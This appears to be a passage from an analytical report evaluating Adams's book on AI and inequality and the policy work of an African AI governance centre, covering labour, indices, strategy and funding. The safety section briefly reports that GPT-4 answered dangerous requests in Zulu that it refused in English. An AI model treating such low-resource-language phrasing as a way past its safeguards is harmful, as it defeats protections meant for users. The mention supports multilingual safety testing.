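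The general pattern is real. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt but makes hardly any of the electronics that contain it. AI's contribution to this pattern is much less clear. Most cobalt goes into batteries, mainly for cars and portable devices, which people would want even without AI. Data centres need a lot of copper, but higher demand could raise the price Zambia and Congo get for their copper.

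To show that this trade widens the gap, researchers would have to estimate how much mineral demand comes from AI, then compare the extra export earnings with the harm from pollution and unsafe work. Without such estimates, this part of Adams's argument is plausible but untested. A badly run mine can seriously harm people nearby even if national income rises.

Data centres strain water and electricity supplies most in the places where they are built. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, so most of this local burden falls on richer countries. Their carbon emissions, however, warm the whole planet, and poorer countries have less money to adapt. The size of that harm depends on AI's share of total emissions.

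### Data work and outsourced jobs

The companies that train AI models often hire people in poorer countries, through contractors, to label images and screen harmful text. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya who screened text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some had to read descriptions of extreme violence. The low wage does not prove that these workers would have been better off without the job, but lasting psychological harm would be a real loss. Data work brings some income to poorer countries while most of the revenue goes elsewhere, and whether it widens the gap between countries is untested.

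Outsourced office work matters more to national economies. Adams's essay argues that machines are now cheaper than people, so work that rich countries once sent abroad is returning to them. It cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI could fully automate up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. That figure is the top of the 2% to 5% range in a 2024 study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. The study also estimated that AI could make 8% to 14% of jobs more productive, but that poor digital access would prevent nearly half of these from benefiting. The study therefore supports Adams's argument about late adoption more than her argument about mass automation.

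The essay also says automation will hit less educated workers hardest. That fits older factory automation better than generative AI, which mostly affects office tasks. According to figures that Cerutti and colleagues cite, 26% of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 60% in advanced economies. But these figures describe a country's own jobs and don't measure how much it would lose if foreign clients automated the work they now send there.

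Call centres provide the best test so far. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. In the firm's quarterly figures, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight quarters, all in the last two years. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has grown. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres.

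The Philippines, one of the largest outsourcing centres, has so far avoided the decline. In his Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that the country's contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. The figures come from the industry's own association, which has cut its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the original target was too ambitious, and says hiring might have been stronger without AI.

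The two sets of figures are compatible. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, so the Philippines could have won a larger share of a shrinking industry. AI may also help offshore workers compete. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better translation makes it easier to trade labour between countries. Punongbayan also cites a study in which AI assistance raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 15% and helped the least experienced most. Higher productivity protects jobs only if lower prices bring in enough new business.

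The evidence so far shows pressure on a common route into office work, but not the broad loss that Adams predicts. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who move to other jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

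## How the argument shaped the Observatory's work

Adams ends *The New Empire of AI* with a chapter on remedies, and set out a practical programme in a September 2025 article for The Conversation. The article appeared shortly before the G20's digital ministers met in Cape Town. In it, Adams calls for action in five areas:

- *Compute.* African countries should seek money for regional data centres and clusters of AI chips, pool resources across borders, and press foreign providers to disclose who controls access.
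- *Data.* Governments should pass strong data protection laws and set up regional data commons, which are shared collections that researchers can use under common rules. Adams objects that outsiders often take African data without paying fairly for it.
- *Languages.* Datasets, speech tools and models in African languages need dedicated investment. Adams's example is Zuzi, a chatbot from a Cape Town non-profit that tells survivors of gender-based violence about their rights in several South African languages.
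- *Skills.* Schools and universities should teach AI and data science, and public campaigns should explain AI's risks as well as its benefits.
- *Safety and governance.* Governments should push for an African AI safety institute, require audits of high-risk systems, and take part in the bodies that set global standards.

Most of these measures would help countries adopt AI and adapt it to local needs, but would do less to reduce the concentration of profit. Adams points to the more than $8 billion that Europe has pooled for shared supercomputers, which is about a fifth of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A similar African fund would be too small to make Africa a rival to the leading developers, though it could give researchers machines to work on.

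### Ideas that came before the book

The Observatory opened more than two years before the book came out, so the book can't have set its original agenda. But many of the book's ideas were already present when the Observatory was founded. In its founding statement in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the Observatory refers to Africa's colonial memory and promises to bring African voices, experiences and values into debates about AI.

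Adams's May 2022 paper for the Africa Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Berlin, includes several examples that anticipate the book. Amazon was building a 150,000-square-metre site in Cape Town on land from which Dutch colonisers had dispossessed the Khoi and San peoples. In Dadaab, a refugee camp in Kenya, residents labelled data for AI systems in tents full of computers.

The paper also faulted African governments and companies. South Africa's social security agency hired a company to pay welfare grants through a digital identity system. The company's parent used data on about 18 million recipients to sell them loans, then took the repayments out of their grants. In Uganda, the authorities used Huawei's face recognition to find and arrest opposition supporters.

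Adams's 2022 paper made more far-reaching financial proposals than the later article. It suggested that African countries could cooperate on taxing multinational social media companies, and that communities should receive dividends when developers use their data. It also recommended better infrastructure, training for officials, and foreign aid that builds lasting expertise in AI governance.

The Observatory later did much of what the paper recommended, but that does not prove Adams's views were the cause. Its funder, AI4D, wanted policy research, and almost any African institute in this field would train officials and advise governments. The Observatory's concern with inequality between countries is more distinctive, and is clearest in its work on who writes the rules for AI.

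### Who writes the rules

The best-known policy document Adams has worked on is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's five aims are to gain AI's benefits, limit its risks, build capabilities such as compute and skills, cooperate across borders, and attract investment. Its 15 action areas include a larger African role in global AI governance.

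It is hard to tell how much of the strategy is Adams's work. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) reported that the African Union Commission and UNESCO had appointed her a lead consultant to draft it. After the strategy was adopted, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) claimed a "pivotal role" for itself and credited both Adams and Ayantola Alayande, a researcher there. The strategy's acknowledgements list Adams among dozens of contributors but do not include Alayande. An African Union working group had taken up the project by 2021, so it did not start with Adams.

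The strategy is also more optimistic than the book. It acknowledges an AI divide between countries, but calls AI a "strategic asset" and cites a PwC forecast as a sign of economic promise. Adams treats the same forecast as evidence of inequality. In 2022, she pointed out that Africa's share was too small to feature in PwC's chart. Because the strategy needed the approval of governments across Africa, it was unlikely to describe AI as an empire.

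UNESCO also appointed the Observatory's team to assess how ready nine countries were to apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The countries were Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. In each, the team works with ministries and local experts to review laws, institutions and skills, then recommends next steps. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's first annual report, the team had completed four assessments, and those for Kenya and South Africa were public. This work gives African experts a larger role, although UNESCO designed the method.

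The Africa-Asia policymaker network, which grew out of the meeting where the Observatory launched, now also includes officials from Indonesia. The Global Center on AI Governance became its secretariat in 2025. At India's AI summit in February 2026, members held a private discussion of infrastructure, regulation and safety, which led to a published discussion paper. The Center's 2025/26 report does not mention any resulting law or joint policy.

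Adams's economic concerns are much clearer in the African Observatory on Responsible AI's 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In it, the Observatory warns that AI may come to benefit "a handful of powerful states, actors, and private interests". It asks for a global fund to build compute in poorer countries, a fair share of the value created from African data, and a separate discussion of structural inequality, including monopoly. It also proposes a global convention on AI and human rights. Unlike most training programmes, these demands would require rich countries and large companies to give something up.

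### Asking South Africans about AI

Adams's view that affected people should help shape AI raises the question of what they know about it. Leah Junck and Imani Maliti studied this in *Beyond the Hype*, the report on the Observatory's nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans aged 16 and over. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error under two percentage points. The margin for a national household survey is usually somewhat larger, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes.

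In one study, about two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, and one in three had never heard of it. This supports Adams's call for public education, since people are unlikely to challenge a loan refusal if they don't know that software contributed to it. It does not establish that AI has harmed people who know little about it. The Center hopes to repeat the study in other African countries, where awareness could be quite different.

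The Center's courses are a more direct response. It runs certificate courses with three South African universities, and more than 1,000 people registered for its free online course. Women in Focus, an Observatory programme, pays for African women to attend courses and conferences and publishes interviews with women who work in AI. One interviewee, Kauna Malgwi, moderated Facebook content in Nairobi and has campaigned for better conditions for moderators.

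### Measuring rights

Many AI rankings reward investment, research and computing power, so rich countries tend to do well. The Global Index instead measures what governments do to protect people. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews it alongside eight others, including the AI and Democratic Values Index, which also rates countries on rights. Few other indexes of this kind have gathered as much evidence from local researchers.

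*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the first edition, covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. A researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 topics such as children's rights, labour protection and access to redress. For each topic, the team scored three kinds of evidence: government frameworks (laws, policies and guidelines), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society. The team then averaged the scores for each kind and adjusted them using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and free expression.

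The adjustment can change a country's score a lot. Suppose two countries both score 60 for their frameworks, but the adjustment factor is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. If the factor multiplies the score, the results are 54 and 30. The adjustment is reasonable, because a law does little good if courts don't enforce it. But it means that part of the gap between Europe and Africa comes from general measures of government, compiled by two organisations in Washington, rather than from anything specific to AI.

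The first edition found that 39% of the countries had a national AI strategy, but most of these strategies were hard to enforce. Only 33 countries had a framework protecting workers as AI spreads, and only seven of those were enforceable laws. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), the top five countries were the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

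Adams and Nicolás Grossman launched the second edition in Geneva in July 2026 (Kuria, 2026, *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026*). It covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025 and distinguishes more clearly between having a policy and implementing it. The main results come from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

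| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics covered, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Average number of topics covered, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of frameworks that are not binding, second edition | 42% | 78% |
| Average score out of 100, second edition | 55 | 27 |

Rich countries covered 3.3 times as many topics as poorer countries in the first edition and 2.4 times as many in the second, but their absolute lead grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The difference in legal force may matter more than either measure, because people can't usually take a government to court for ignoring a strategy.

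Africa had the lowest regional average, at 22. Only six of the 39 African countries in the study beat the global average of about 35: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Just 21% of the African frameworks were legally enforceable. Nigeria ranked first in Africa and 38th overall, with 45.93 points, but *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* (Whitehead, 2026) cautions that a high rank for governance is not the same as deploying AI. Kyrgyzstan scored higher than South Korea, Singapore and China, so the ranking doesn't measure technical strength.

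The Center also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. It documented unacceptably risky uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. These findings partly answer Slobodian's complaint that talk of digital empire excuses local rulers, because they give African voters specific grounds for criticizing their own governments.

However, the Global Index can't be used to test the book's main argument. The first report states that the index does not measure what large AI companies do in different parts of the world. A country can therefore score well for protecting its own citizens while its companies underpay data workers abroad. European countries took the top ten places in the second edition, but this is little evidence of how European companies treat people elsewhere.

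### Safety and local harms

Samuel Segun led the Center's main paper on safety, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), with Adams among its many co-authors. It covers disinformation, surveillance, cybercrime, job losses and environmental damage, and argues that weak institutions and poverty could make these harms worse in Africa. The paper proposes a five-part plan:

- policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable people first
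- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with safety tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The language tests address a weakness that researchers at Brown University found in 2023, when GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests in Zulu that it refused in English. Newer models may do better, but developers have to test them in each language to find out.

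The plan overlaps with the African Union's strategy, which had already called for an annual conference on AI safety. It also overlaps with the safety institute that Adams recommended a month later. The Center's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has begun some of the work. One of its projects brings community organisations together to record how AI harms women and girls.

This idea of safety is broader than the one common at leading AI companies, which also worry about catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Those dangers would affect Africans too, and the Hub includes technical work on making systems reliable and secure. But a small institute facing a long list of harms would have to decide which to address first.

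### Effects on policy

Most of what the Center reports as impact is output or recognition. Its 2025/26 report counts 97 independent sources that cite its work and 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts. The Global Index alone appeared in more than 30 publications, including some from the OECD and the governments of Australia and New Zealand. These citations show that officials know about the work, but a policy that cites it might have been the same without it.

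The African Union's strategy is the strongest evidence of influence, because the Union confirms in the text that Adams contributed. The strategy's effect on governments is less certain. In its UN submission, the Observatory complains that African frameworks lack enforceable mandates across the continent, and that initiatives often start from nothing, run out of money and collapse.

The growth in policies between the two editions of the Global Index isn't good evidence of influence either. Many governments wrote AI policies in those years, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent and while UNESCO and others were offering help. To show an effect, researchers would need to find a law or budget that changed after the Center's advice, and officials who could explain the change.

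### Companies as clients

Some of the Center's commissions concern the client's own business. In 2025, Google commissioned a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which oversee Google's use of personal data. The same set of projects included a white paper on cloud policy, and Google sells cloud services. The Center first taught its course on the economics of AI, which covers markets, labour and power, in partnership with Google. The 2025/26 report lists Google and Meta as partners rather than funders, although both commissioned work.

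In its UN submission, the Observatory cites its work on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey as useful background for tackling market dominance. It does not mention that Meta's regional policy team commissioned the Center's report on aligning those rules. Of the 30 people from outside the Center who took part in the consultation, four worked for Meta and one for Google. The Observatory also writes that data labellers and content moderators have too little say in AI governance, yet the list of participants includes no trade union or organisation of data workers.

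None of this proves that companies changed the findings. The submission recommends enforceable minimum standards and criticises monopoly, which Meta is unlikely to have wanted. It also favours flexible frameworks over detailed rules. That position suits large companies, but African officials with few staff to enforce such rules may prefer it too. In 2022, well before Google's commissions, Adams was already sceptical of laws that require companies to store data locally.

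The Center describes itself as independent. The reason given in the submission for involving companies is that they help decide AI's future, so discussions of human rights need to reach the people who build it. That is a good reason to consult companies but not to take commissions from them. The Center would reassure readers more by publishing the value of each contract and whether the client could edit the result.

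Philanthropic money raises a milder version of the problem. The Gates Foundation awarded more than $7.5 million to 50 projects using generative AI in poorer countries. The Center led a network of experts that supported these projects and reported on whether the technology was useful and safe, so the Center was not a detached evaluator. On the other hand, a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa had funding from Luminate, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. This report, the output closest to the book's argument, places digital technology within Africa's longer history of extraction.

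Adams has also co-written a more hopeful paper with SAS, an American software company whose head of data ethics, Reggie Townsend, sits on the Center's advisory board. The partnership does not necessarily explain the paper's optimism, since Adams's article for The Conversation also begins with the good that AI could do in farming, health and education if governments steer it well.

### Public money from abroad

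Canadian and British funding does not seem to have raised those countries' scores. In the second edition of the Global Index, Canada scored 55.17, below Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, and Britain fell from fourth place to seventh, although the change in method makes the two editions' rankings hard to compare. The index scores each government mainly on what it does at home, which is convenient for rich donors, but the UNESCO and OECD principles on which it is based have much the same focus.

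Dependence on foreign budgets is a more practical risk. IDRC lists USAID among the funders of the first edition, and the US government dismantled that agency in 2025. The second edition went ahead with money from Canada, Britain and a Latin American development bank. But Adams and colleagues had planned to publish the index every year until 2030, and the second edition took two years. The Center now gets at least some public money from Africa, through South Africa's science department.
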